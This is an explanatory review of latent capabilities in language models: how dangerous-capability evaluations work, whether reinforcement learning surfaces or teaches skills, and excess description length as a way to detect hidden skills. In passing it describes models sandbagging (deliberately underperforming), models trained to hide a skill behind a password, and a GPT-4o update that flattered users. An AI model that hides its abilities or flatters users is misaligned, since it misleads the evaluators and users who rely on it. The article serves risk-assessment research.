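# Latent capabilities in language models and the limits of pre-release risk assessment

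## What is a latent capability, and why does it trouble risk assessment?

A latent capability is a skill that a language model does not show under ordinary prompting but does show after a small intervention, such as a better prompt, a set of software tools or a short round of further training. Before release, developers test their most capable models for dangerous skills, chiefly in biology and cybersecurity, and use the results to decide whether to release a model and what protection it needs. If the tests miss a skill that someone else can later bring out, those decisions are based on an underestimate of what the model can do. The concern is greatest for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and train further.

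### How developers make a language model

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters, that turn a piece of text into a prediction of what comes next. In pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, the developer runs an enormous body of text through the model and adjusts the weights after each wrong prediction. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. The result is a base model, which continues text but doesn't reliably answer questions. Given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions, since web pages contain both. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) conclude from earlier experiments that a model seems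 to learn most of its core knowledge during pretraining, and that this knowledge is hard to remove later.

Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect example requests with good responses and adjust the weights until the model produces responses like them. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes its own attempts, without needing example responses. A scoring procedure rewards the better attempts, and the weights shift so that rewarded behavior becomes more frequent. The rewards can reflect human preferences or come from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests.

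Fine-tuning doesn't have to change every weight. A popular method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction to them. For example, a square table of weights, *W*, with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA replaces *W* with *W* + *BA*, where *B* has 4,096 rows and 8 columns and *A* has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Training adjusts only the 65,536 numbers in *B* and *A*, one for every 256 in the original table, so it needs much less memory. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), published jointly by the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, estimates that a skilled developer with a single server can use such tools.

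### What open weights allow

The user of a closed model sends text to the developer's servers and gets text back. The developer can filter requests, watch for abuse and shut down accounts. The user of an open-weight model has a copy of the weights and can run the model offline on private data, study its internals, or adapt it to a language that no large company serves. They can also switch off external filters, train away the model's refusals, or train it for a harmful task.

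No one can recall a model's weights once other people have downloaded them. Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then returned to the previous version after outsiders found that the new one flattered users and encouraged self-harm. It can't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month from the sharing site Hugging Face. A hosting site can delete its copy, which stops many casual users, but anyone who has saved the weights can keep using them or post them elsewhere.

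Open models trailed closed ones by only a few months in October 2026, though closed systems held the top eight places on one prominent leaderboard, according to the *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of an article in MIT Technology Review. The same article covered a dispute over GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August 2026. Anthropic argued that the model poses a major cyberattack risk because anyone can download and modify it. Tse and colleagues describe the release as careful, with vetted security partners testing the model before Z.ai published the weights. Both sides have a commercial interest, since Anthropic's main products are closed models and Z.ai helped write the framework that praises its own release.

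### How a dangerous-capability evaluation works

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, set out the usual workflow for testing an existing model. Cybersecurity makes a convenient example.

Evaluators start from a threat model, which describes who might do harm, how they would do it, and where the language model would help. For example, they might consider a criminal group that has money and patience but cannot find unknown flaws in software.

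Evaluators can't let the model attack a real hospital, so they then design a proxy task, which is a safe task that requires the same skill, such as breaking into a practice network with planted flaws. Barnett and Thiergart point out that failure on a proxy is reassuring only if a model would have to be able to succeed at it to carry out the real attack. If the model could cause the harm another way, its failure on the practice network is little evidence of safety.

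Evaluators next try to get the model to do as well as it can, a process called elicitation. They rewrite prompts, supply a code editor and a terminal, allow many attempts, and write scaffolding, the software that lets a model plan and act over many steps. They may use a helpful-only model, a version that the developer has trained not to refuse. The amount of effort can change the result greatly. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example from early cybersecurity tests, in which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of a set of software flaws. With new scaffolding, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when it had several.

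How hard evaluators try depends partly on their budget. In 2024 METR, an organization that tests AI models, wrote elicitation guidelines that it hoped a small, experienced team could follow within a month. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers goes further and requires elicitation that matches the abilities of likely misusers. *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, compared eight developers' reports on their leading models and found that five did not mention elicitation methods, including the reports on Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1, both open-weight models.

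Evaluators score the attempts, often by the share of tasks solved. Some report pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. For independent attempts that each succeed with probability *p*, this equals 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A model that solves a task one time in ten therefore has a pass@1 of 10% and a pass@12 of about 72%, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing the number of attempts.

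Finally, the developer compares the score with a capability threshold, the level of hazardous ability at which its policy requires stronger protection. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. The next level up, "Critical", covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. No practice network measures that ability directly, so the comparison takes judgment. In 2026 OpenAI wrote that preliminary results for Astra, then an upcoming model, were strong enough that it could not rule out the Critical level. Weak scores are harder for risk assessment, because a strong score at least puts people on guard.

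### Refusal, underperformance and inability

A model can score badly because it refuses, because it performs below its ability, or because it lacks the skill. In a hypothetical example, evaluators give three models the same 100 tasks, each to find a planted flaw in a small program. The developer's threshold is 50 tasks solved.

| Model | As released | Helpful-only version | Helpful-only version after brief training on a few hundred examples |
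|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | 5 | 70 | 72 |
| Underperforms | 20 | 21 | 66 |
| Lacks the skill | 5 | 6 | 9 |

As released, all three models score well below the threshold. The refusing model declines 93 tasks and solves five of the seven it attempts. Anyone who reads the transcripts will see the refusals, and evaluators can get around them by testing a helpful-only version of the model.

An underperforming model attempts every task but does poorly. It may answer in three lines when the task needs three pages of working, or fail to use the terminal. It might also be doing badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging and which OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists as a subject for further study. Removing refusals changes almost nothing here, because the model wasn't refusing the tasks.

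The model without the skill also attempts every task, and still fails after the brief training. Much longer training, on tens of thousands of worked tasks, might raise its score to 55, but that would be teaching the model a skill it lacked.

Refusal and underperformance both hide latent capabilities. If a model does both, a helpful-only version reveals only part of what it can do. Some developers treat the two as separate problems. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a company that aims to overcome refusals and, separately, to avoid underestimating the model. The company still received only half marks for elicitation because it had not linked its own effort to the effort real attackers might make.

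It is much harder to tell whether a model is underperforming or lacks the ability. The transcripts may look alike in both cases, and the natural remedy of giving the model some training could in principle either bring out a skill it already has or teach it a new one.

### The argument in four premises

The case against relying on test scores from before release runs as follows.

1. Some hazardous skills are in the model before RL.
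2. Surfacing them is cheap.
3. People other than the tester can do it later.
4. The decision to release rests on the earlier score.

The developer is therefore treating what the model has been shown to do, which is a lower bound on its capabilities, as an upper bound.

A model scores *s* in testing, the threshold is *T*, and *C* is the highest score that anyone will later get out of the weights. Leaving statistical noise aside, the test establishes that *s* ≤ *C*. The developer releases the model if *s* < *T*, but safety requires *C* < *T*, which does not follow from either inequality. For the underperforming model in the table, *s* is 20, *T* is 50 and *C* is at least 66. Barnett and Thiergart identify the assumption used in practice to infer *C* < *T*, which is that a model probably lacks the dangerous skill if evaluators cannot make it do well. In their view, no test of observed behavior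 can set a true upper bound on what a model can do, though for misuse it would be enough to bound what attackers can get it to do.

The premise that hazardous skills are present before RL needs evidence from base models, on hazardous tasks or very similar ones. Results on school mathematics would be suggestive at best. "In the model" must also mean more than "quick to learn", or the premise would be true of almost any skill. Researchers disagree about how much RL adds to a base model.

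"Cheap" has to mean cheap for the people in the threat model. Nearly any fine-tuning is cheap compared with pretraining, which can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but that comparison tells us little about what a small criminal group could afford. The estimate must also include expertise and training examples, along with computing time. Casper and colleagues note that even when a model resists thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning, running those steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. They leave open whether obtaining the training data is the real obstacle. Tse and colleagues see a higher barrier for the very largest models, because just running and tuning them takes substantial computing power.

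To bring out the skill later, other people need access to the model and must get further than the tester did. Anyone can access a model with open weights. With a closed model, an outsider would have to use the developer's fine-tuning service, if there is one, or steal the weights. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and actors with resources like a developer's own, and point out that one capable team can publish a modified model for everybody else to download. Evaluators normally have an advantage over attackers, because they can fine-tune the model and work with versions that do not refuse. Barnett and Thiergart observe that this advantage largely disappears once the weights are public. Attackers can also use methods that researchers invent after the test.

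The premise about the release decision concerns how companies behave, and their written policies are more cautious than the argument might suggest. OpenAI's framework, as quoted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company keep its standard protections if a model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, in effect an unquantified safety margin. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from GovAI, recounts how Anthropic substantially rewrote that policy in February 2026. The premise therefore holds only if practice falls short of what the policies say, either because the margin is too small to cover later gains or because the developer never tested what fine-tuning could do. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss,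 whose developer had reported testing it with adversarial fine-tuning before release.

A pre-release test can understate risk even if the base model has no latent hazardous skill. If outsiders can train the skill into the model for a few hundred dollars, its score before release is still not a ceiling on what it can do afterward, and it makes no difference to an attacker whether the training surfaced the skill or added it. Latency matters because it is a reason to expect low costs, since bringing out an existing skill should take fewer examples and less computing than building one from nothing. If models mostly gain new skills through RL, outsiders may need something closer to a developer's own data and budget, and a pre-release test would miss less.

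## Does reinforcement learning surface old skills or teach new ones?

An ordinary test score can't show whether RL taught a model new skills or surfaced old ones. If a model solves 30% of a set of problems before RL and 60% afterward, it may have learned to solve new problems, or it may have become more consistent on problems it already solved occasionally. To tell these apart, researchers give the model many attempts at each problem before and after RL and compare pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in *k* attempts, at large *k*.

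Suppose a base model solves a certain problem in 1% of its attempts. It will nearly always fail a test that allows one try, but its chance of at least one success is about 63% over 100 independent attempts (1 − 0.99^100) and about 92% over 256. The chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is called pass@k. If RL then raises the success rate on a single try from 1% to 60%, pass@256 rises only from about 92% to nearly 100%. If the base model can never solve a problem, its pass@k stays at zero however large *k* gets. The scores of the two models should therefore meet as *k* grows if RL only surfaces existing skills, while a gap should remain if it teaches new ones.

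Researchers estimate pass@*k* by drawing *n* attempts, counting the *c* successes, and computing 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*), where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. This is the share of possible sets of *k* attempts that include at least one success. For example, one success in four attempts gives a pass@2 of 1 − 3/6, or 50%.

### Base models catch up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. For mathematics, it compared base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters from the open-weight Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families with versions that had gone straight from pretraining to RL. Both versions received the same prompt and up to 1,024 attempts at each problem.

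The RL-trained models solved more problems than the base models when each had one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem (*k* = 128). Yue and colleagues also trained their own 7-billion-parameter model with RL and tested it on 821 competition problems excluded from that training.

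| RL steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After RL training, the single-attempt score nearly tripled, but the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell. Of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, an American school competition, the base model solved 23. The RL-trained model solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

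With enough attempts, a model may reach a correct number by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On a set of grade-school questions, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 it rarely got right. On the AIME, it had one for five out of six, though that is a small sample. Programming is a better check, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by accident, and the pattern there was the same. However, the programming runs started from models that had already had some post-training, so they show that RL added little to those models but not how much of the skill came from pretraining.

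*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same result for a newer model, Qwen3-4B. On 120 AIME problems, RL raised the model's single-attempt score from 10.3% to 19.8%, but with 256 attempts per problem, the base model solved 61.6% and the RL-trained model 61.4%.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues then looked for the decisions behind the gain. They let the base model write each solution, but wherever its top choice for the next token (a word or part of one) differed from the RL-trained model's, they used the RL-trained model's choice. These substitutions made up about 4% of the text and recovered 90.5% of the single-attempt gain. Making the base model begin with "Alright", as the RL-trained model habitually did, recovered 35% of the gain. A cruder imitation, which inserted "Wait" at fixed places, cut the base model's score from 10% to 4.5%. A well-chosen prompt can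 thus produce part of the gain from RL, but the larger part depended on choices that only the trained model supplied. The researchers caution that their experiment doesn't show whether RL created any new lines of reasoning.

### Why RL needs an occasional success

The way RL assigns credit explains much of this. In GRPO, a popular RL algorithm, the model makes a group of attempts at the same problem, and each attempt gets credit equal to its reward minus the group's average. (Some versions also divide by the spread of the rewards.) If one attempt in eight succeeds, the average is 1/8, so the success gets +7/8 and each failure gets −1/8. If all eight fail, every attempt gets zero credit and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model with a 1% success rate will have at least one success in a group of eight only about 8% of the time.

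Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model*, showed how to get past this obstacle. Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, ordinary RL lowered average pass@256 in mathematics by 0.5 percentage points. They then briefly fine-tuned each model on a teacher's solutions to 20 problems at or just beyond the edge of its ability, applied RL, and repeated the cycle three times. This raised average pass@256 to 9.8 points above that of the base models. The teacher's solutions supplied the first successes, and RL made them reliable. Yue and colleagues likewise found that distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions, raised scores at every *k*. Post-training can clearly teach new skills, and the dispute is about whether RL can do so without a teacher's solutions.

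### The case that RL teaches

One reply to Yue and colleagues is that the RL runs they studied were too short. NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes a much longer run, in which a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained for about 16,000 GPU-hours on roughly 136,000 problems. Its single-attempt scores improved by 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in programming and 54.8% on logic puzzles. These gains alone don't show that the model learned new skills, because single-attempt scores also rise when a model uses an old skill more reliably. The large gain on logic puzzles hints at new skills, though, since contrived puzzles are probably scarcer in pretraining text than school mathematics.

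Nobody outside the companies knows exactly what text Qwen or Llama trained on, which makes it hard to say what is new to them. To avoid this problem, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, pretrained their own models. These models had 100 million parameters and were trained on artificial word problems that took two to ten arithmetic operations. The researchers then applied RL with problems from one of four ranges of difficulty, and counted a solution as correct only if every intermediate step was right.

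On problems as long as those in pretraining, RL improved pass@1 but did not change pass@128, as Yue and colleagues would predict. RL on slightly longer problems, with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model sometimes solved, raised pass@128 by as much as 42%. The improvement extended to problems of 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved. Training on problems too far beyond the model's range did not produce these gains.

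A second experiment varied how much of the pretraining text used a particular story setting. The pretraining problems in that setting were always the simplest ones. When the setting made up 0.1% of the text or less, RL couldn't transfer the model's skill to it. At 1%, RL enabled the model to solve problems of up to 20 operations in that setting. On this account, Yue and colleagues found no expansion because they tested kinds of mathematics and programming that are common on the internet.

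Tool use is closer to what an attacker would want from a model. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions that need two searches, the second depending on the result of the first. With 64 attempts per question, the original model solved 77 of 100 questions. The RL-trained model solved 81, including five that the original had missed, but failed one that the original had solved. Zhai and colleagues take this as evidence of new capability, but it is weak evidence because chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five. A model with a 1% success rate on a question also has about an even chance of failing 64 times in a row, so the original model may already have been able to solve some of the five.

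### Predicting the result from the base model

Two papers from November 2026 try to predict what RL will achieve before it starts. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) measures how often the model already produces a complete solution and whether it can perform each step separately. Qu taught three small models two operations on strings of digits, but never showed them the two combined. The models performed each operation almost perfectly. Before RL, none of them solved any of 150 test problems that combined the operations, with 64 attempts at each. After identical RL, two still scored zero, while the third, Google's Gemma-3-1B, solved about 48% on a single attempt.

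Qu found a likely explanation in Gemma's training records. Before RL, the model solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, so RL had some correct answers to reward. Models that had learned only one of the operations stayed at zero throughout. Fine-tuning on 100 examples of the combined task was enough for the other two models that knew both operations to start solving it, and RL then raised one of them from 6% to 45%.

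Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, quantified the same idea. Their models played puzzle games in which the usual tool for an obstacle sometimes stops working and the player should switch to another. The researchers controlled how often the pretraining games included a timely switch. When it appeared in one decision out of 23, most runs with small groups learned it. When it appeared in one out of 232 or rarer, none of 90 runs learned it, and RL made switching even rarer.

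They used the base model to calculate how many groups could be expected to contain at least one winning switch, and from that number they could predict which runs would succeed. Runs with about 10 such groups had a 10% chance of learning the skill, those with 35 had a 50% chance and those with 80 had a 90% chance. The one-in-232 setting had failed at first, but with four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned to switch.

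If a model succeeds at a task once in 10,000 attempts, a group of eight attempts would contain a success about 0.08% of the time. Getting 35 groups with a success would therefore take around 44,000 groups, or 350,000 attempts. The figure of 35 comes from toy models with at most 85 million parameters and will differ elsewhere. The general relationship, that a larger training budget can bring a skill within reach when a smaller one can't, is more likely to carry over.

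### How far the evidence goes

In mathematics, the evidence indicates that RL of ordinary length mostly makes a model reliable at what it could already do occasionally, at least on material that pretraining covers well. RL can also combine skills into solutions that the base model almost never produces, if some attempts succeed during training. None of these experiments shows RL teaching a skill when the model lacked its component parts. Allen-Zhu (2025) similarly warns in *Physics of Language Models* that basic reasoning skills missing at the end of pretraining can be hard to add later.

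The evidence for programming supports the same conclusion but is weaker because of the models those RL runs started from. The models are also small by current standards, and leading developers use far more RL than any of these experiments did. Longer training on more varied tasks could lead RL to teach more new skills relative to the old ones it surfaces.

Very little of this work concerns biology or cyber operations. *PertMind* (2026) describes a model that predicts how cells respond to interventions. Its developers fine-tuned it on worked examples before RL, because reward alone gives little guidance to a model that rarely reasons in the required way. Their explanation fits the pattern, but they offered it to justify a design choice and didn't set out to test it. *When Does RL Help Medical VLMs?* (2026) comes closer to a test, though it studies models that interpret medical images, a task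 very different from planning laboratory work with a pathogen. RL helped where the models already had some success. Elsewhere it helped little, and pass@16 sometimes fell.

In cybersecurity, *A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness of AI-enabled Security Orchestration, Automation* (2026) cites a survey of more than 160 papers on AI security agents, of which only eight used RL or a related method. Most work in the field concerned defense. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) credits RL with gains of about six points on two tests of security analysis, but it does not compare results over many attempts before and after RL.

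*Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges* (2025) covers a more relevant skill, solving code-breaking puzzles with software tools. RL with hints raised an 8-billion-parameter model's pass@8 by 0.80, on a scale from 0 to 1. The improvement came within the first 50 training steps, and the researchers attributed this to a prompt that steered the model toward proper use of its tools. Such a quick gain suggests that RL surfaced an existing skill, but eight attempts are too few to tell whether the model already had it.

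### What each answer means for risk

If RL mostly surfaces skills the base model already has, evaluators should assess the base model, giving it many attempts and some brief training. The RL-trained model's score on a single attempt would be a poor guide to the skills it contains. Outsiders could draw out more of them with little effort, perhaps using a few examples or a small set of trainable parameters.

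Reinforcement learning that only surfaces old skills can still make a model much more dangerous, especially when an attacker can't easily tell whether an attempt has succeeded. Software can immediately check whether a break-in worked, so an attacker can run a model with a 1% success rate a hundred times. Someone following a laboratory protocol might spend weeks finding out that it was wrong, so a model that is right 60% of the time is far more useful to them than one that is right 1% of the time.

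If RL teaches new skills, the risk depends more on who can afford long training. Allen-Zhu puts 40,000 hours on H200 chips at roughly $100,000, and at that rate NVIDIA's 16,000 hours would cost about $40,000. A well-funded criminal group could pay that, though the model was tiny and a larger one would cost much more. The group would also need thousands of suitable problems and an automatic way to score the answers, which is easier for hacking than for biology. A small group might therefore be unable to make a model much more capable than it was in pre-release tests, but a state could. Developers would have to repeat their tests after each substantial round of RL, and any developer that publishes RL-trained weights gives others the skills it paid to train.

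The evidence points to a mixture of the two, but an assessor can't assume a middle case for every skill, because the answer can vary from one skill to the next within the same model. For hazardous skills, nobody has published the measurements that would show which case applies. Repeated sampling is of limited help, because a model that fails a problem 64 times in a row could still have a true success rate of nearly 5%, which is plenty for RL to work with. Qu's Gemma model failed 9,600 times across 150 problems and then learned to solve about half of them.

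A model may also be able to do more than its high-*k* score shows. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) found that repeatedly refining the prompt improved a model's performance on hacking exercises more than repeated sampling did. Cai and colleagues showed that a few dozen good solutions from a teacher can move the limit that sampling was supposed to find. An assessor who sees only failures needs another way to tell a rare skill from a missing one. One option is to measure how much the model has to learn from training data before it succeeds, which is the idea behind excess description length (EDL).

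## How can a latent capability be told from an absent one?

Before fine-tuning, a model that has a skill but doesn't show it can get the same score as a model that lacks it. *The Elicitation Game* (2025) demonstrates this with models that the researchers had trained to hide a skill unless the prompt contained a password. On a programming task, only fine-tuning brought out the skill in the models designed to hide it best. An evaluator who used only prompts would have concluded that those models couldn't do the task.

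Since fine-tuning can also teach a new skill, the speed of learning is a better clue to a latent capability than the final score. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 800 entries from a catalog of codes for medical signs and symptoms (ataxia, for example, is HP:0001251). Before fine-tuning, the model's single most likely answer was correct for 22 of the codes. The researchers counted a code as latent if at least one of 50 varied answers sampled from the original model was correct. The model learned latent codes after an average of 2.9 passes through the training data, and the others after 11.4. By the twentieth pass, it had learned 98.4% of the latent codes, but also 69.7% of the others. Codes are arbitrary facts to memorize, though, so a skill such as finding software flaws may behave differently.

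### Measuring learning in bits

In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) use the speed of learning to calculate excess description length (EDL), the amount of generalizable information, in bits, that a model absorbs from its fine-tuning data. Three of the four researchers work at Anthropic.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer. If it assigns the correct answer probability *p*, its loss on that question is −log₂ *p* bits, so a probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 1 bit and a probability of one in a million gives about 20 bits. The loss is also roughly the number of bits an efficient code would need to send the answer to someone who has the same model. Evaluators can compute the loss on a known answer directly from the model's probabilities, even if the model gives that answer only once in a million attempts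 and repeated sampling, the basis of pass@k, would almost certainly miss it.

Donoway and colleagues explain the measure with two people, Alice and Bob. Both have a copy of the same model and the same 100 questions, but only Alice has the answers. She sends Bob the first answer in a code based on the model's predictions, and both train their copies on that answer. She then uses the updated model to encode the second answer, which may now need a shorter code, and they train again. After 100 answers they have identical trained models, and the total length of Alice's messages is the sum of the model's losses on each answer, measured just before it trained on that answer.

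Part of that total reflects what the model learned, but part of it is unpredictability that remains after training. To remove the second part, Donoway and colleagues subtract the loss that the final model would have on the same number of new questions:

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − *n* × *L*

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on answer *i* before the model trains on it, *n* is the number of training examples, and *L* is the trained model's average loss on new questions of the same kind. Further passes through the data don't change the sum of losses, because Alice has nothing new to send, but they may lower *L*. A developer can compute EDL from an ordinary training log and a set of test questions.

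Suppose two models each train on 100 multiple-choice questions with four options. Both start at chance, with a loss of 2 bits per answer, and end at 0.2 bits, or about 87% probability on the correct option. One example is enough to specify the task for the model with the latent skill, so its loss drops to 0.2 bits immediately. The other model has to learn the skill, and its loss falls by 0.018 bits per example.

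| | Sum of losses during training | 100 × final loss | EDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the skill | 2 + 99 × 0.2 = 21.8 bits | 20 bits | 1.8 bits |
| Lacks the skill | 2 + 1.982 + … + 0.218 = 110.9 bits | 20 bits | 90.9 bits |

Each of these models would get the same scores on tests before and after training. Their EDLs differ by a factor of 50 because EDL depends on the whole course of training between those tests.

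### What raises and lowers EDL

Donoway and colleagues use simplified cases to show what EDL responds to. In one, a model can memorize 100 random answers but does no better on new questions. Encoding each answer takes 2 bits when the model first sees it, and encoding a new answer after training would also take 2 bits, so EDL is 200 − 200 = 0. Evaluators can check their measurement by shuffling the answers in their training set and measuring EDL again. If it stays well above zero, something is wrong with the measurement. EDL can also be negative when a model trains for so long that its predictions on new questions get worse.

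One example can be enough to show a model which kind of reply is wanted. A model asked "What is 2 + 2?" might reasonably reply "4" or "a simple addition problem". If four rules are equally likely and each gives a different answer, encoding the answer in the first example takes 2 bits and identifies the rule. Each later answer then takes 2 fewer bits to encode than it would have without the example.

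Donoway and colleagues overstate this point when they write that a label can carry more information about the rule than the label's own entropy. For a yes-or-no answer, that entropy is at most 1 bit. Suppose only one of eight equally likely rules gives the answer "yes". A "yes" provides 3 bits and identifies the rule, but it comes up only one time in eight. Averaged over both answers, the label carries about 0.54 bits. The error doesn't affect the EDL formula.

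A dangerous skill can be hard to detect when it helps on only a few test questions. A skill that saves Δ bits on a fraction π of the questions lowers the average loss by π × Δ. If fine-tuning brings out a hazardous skill that saves 2 bits on 1% of the questions in a broad cybersecurity exam, the average loss falls by only 0.02 bits, which an evaluator could easily miss. The training and test questions therefore need to concentrate on the skill of concern.

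Many skills have several parts, and a model may need to learn most of them before it does well. Donoway and colleagues represent such a skill as a task with *K* separate concepts, each of which the model learns the first time it sees an example of it. The table compares a task with 100 concepts and a starting loss of 2 bits to a latent skill that one example brings out. Both reach zero loss with enough examples.

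| Training examples | Latent skill: total EDL | Latent skill: EDL per example | 100 new concepts: total EDL | 100 new concepts: EDL per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 bits | 0.20 | 1 bit | 0.10 |
| 100 | 2 bits | 0.02 | 54 bits | 0.54 |
| 200 | 2 bits | 0.01 | 120 bits | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 2 bits | 0.002 | 200 bits | 0.20 |

EDL per example falls from the start for the latent skill, because every example after the first is redundant. For the new concepts, it rises until the model has seen most of them and then falls. Donoway and colleagues treat this difference between the curves as the main way to tell elicitation from teaching.

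With only ten examples, the model that lacks the skill has the lower total EDL because it has learned so little, and its loss on new questions is still about 1.8 bits. An EDL near zero can mean either that the model already knew the answers or that it failed to learn them, so an evaluator has to report EDL with the final score and compare models only at similar levels of performance.

The format of the answers can also make an absent skill look latent. If every training answer begins with "The answer is", a model that lacks the skill will learn those words within a few examples. EDL per example may then fall at first, as it would for a latent skill, and rise only later, when the model starts to learn the content of the answers. Evaluators can avoid this by scoring only that content, or by teaching the format beforehand.

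### The experiments

*Bits That Count* (2026), the companion paper to the theory, tests these predictions on arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. The models included Llama 3 (1 to 8 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 (1.5 to 14 billion) and TinyStories-1B. In many cases, a few bits from a single example brought out a large part of a model's best performance on a task. Teaching a model to perform at a comparable level took orders of magnitude more information.

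Donoway and colleagues report that EDL per token fell steadily as the training set grew when they were eliciting a skill, but rose at first when they were teaching one. When they shuffled the answers, EDL dropped to nearly zero, as the theory requires.

In the most convincing experiment, researchers taught models a skill such as multiplication, written with the usual operator symbols, and then measured EDL on a related task that the models would otherwise have had to learn from scratch. The earlier training cut the information needed by a factor of about 10 to 100, and the pattern changed from one typical of teaching to one typical of elicitation. Because the researchers had taught the skill themselves, they knew it was present. With an ordinary model, nobody can be sure which skills pretraining supplied, so a low EDL might have some other cause.

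They also looked at how much information a small set of trainable parameters can hold. LoRA corrections began to do clearly worse than full fine-tuning above about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trainable parameter for elicitation, and above 1 bit or more for teaching. For a correction with 65,536 parameters, those thresholds are roughly 650 to 6,500 bits for elicitation and at least 65,000 for teaching. For comparison, Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li estimated that language models can store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. Donoway and colleagues don't yet have a theory that explains the two thresholds. The small amount of information needed for elicitation is consistent with an earlier result in *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), where training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the missing performance.

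These results show that EDL can separate clear cases of teaching from clear cases of elicitation. Multiplication is a clear case because researchers can teach it separately and check every answer. A cyberattack combines many skills, and a model may have only some of them. EDL would then combine what it takes to surface those skills with what it takes to learn the rest, and the total wouldn't show how much came from each. None of the tasks in the experiments was a dangerous-capability evaluation.

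### Could a risk assessor use it?

*Bits That Count* proposes EDL as an aid to safety evaluations, and Donoway and colleagues mention safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to deploy. If two models reach the same performance with the same amount of compute, the capability is easier to unlock in the model that needs less information. An assessor could fine-tune a model on training sets of several sizes, plot EDL per example against training set size, and repeat both steps with shuffled answers.

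The result would depend heavily on how they trained the model. In the multiple-choice example, the latent skill had an EDL of 1.8 bits because the loss fell after one example. With a lower learning rate, which makes each update smaller, the same fall might take 20 examples, and EDL would be 18.9 bits. Developers also usually update a model on a batch of many examples at once, which raises EDL because the formula counts every example in the batch at the loss from before the update. With batches of 32, the first batch alone would add 32 × 1.8 = 57.6 bits, even if one example would have been enough. Donoway and colleagues regard this dependence as a real feature of learning and advise holding the training method fixed when comparing models. This makes comparisons fairer, but it doesn't give an assessor an absolute figure for either model.

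Small values are also hard to measure. If the test set is too small and the estimate of the final loss is off by 0.05 bits, multiplying by 100 examples turns that into an error of 5 bits, far more than the 1.8 bits in question. Random variation in the training losses adds to the error. Donoway and colleagues recommend reporting the uncertainty, which in practice means repeating the measurement with different samples or orderings of the data.

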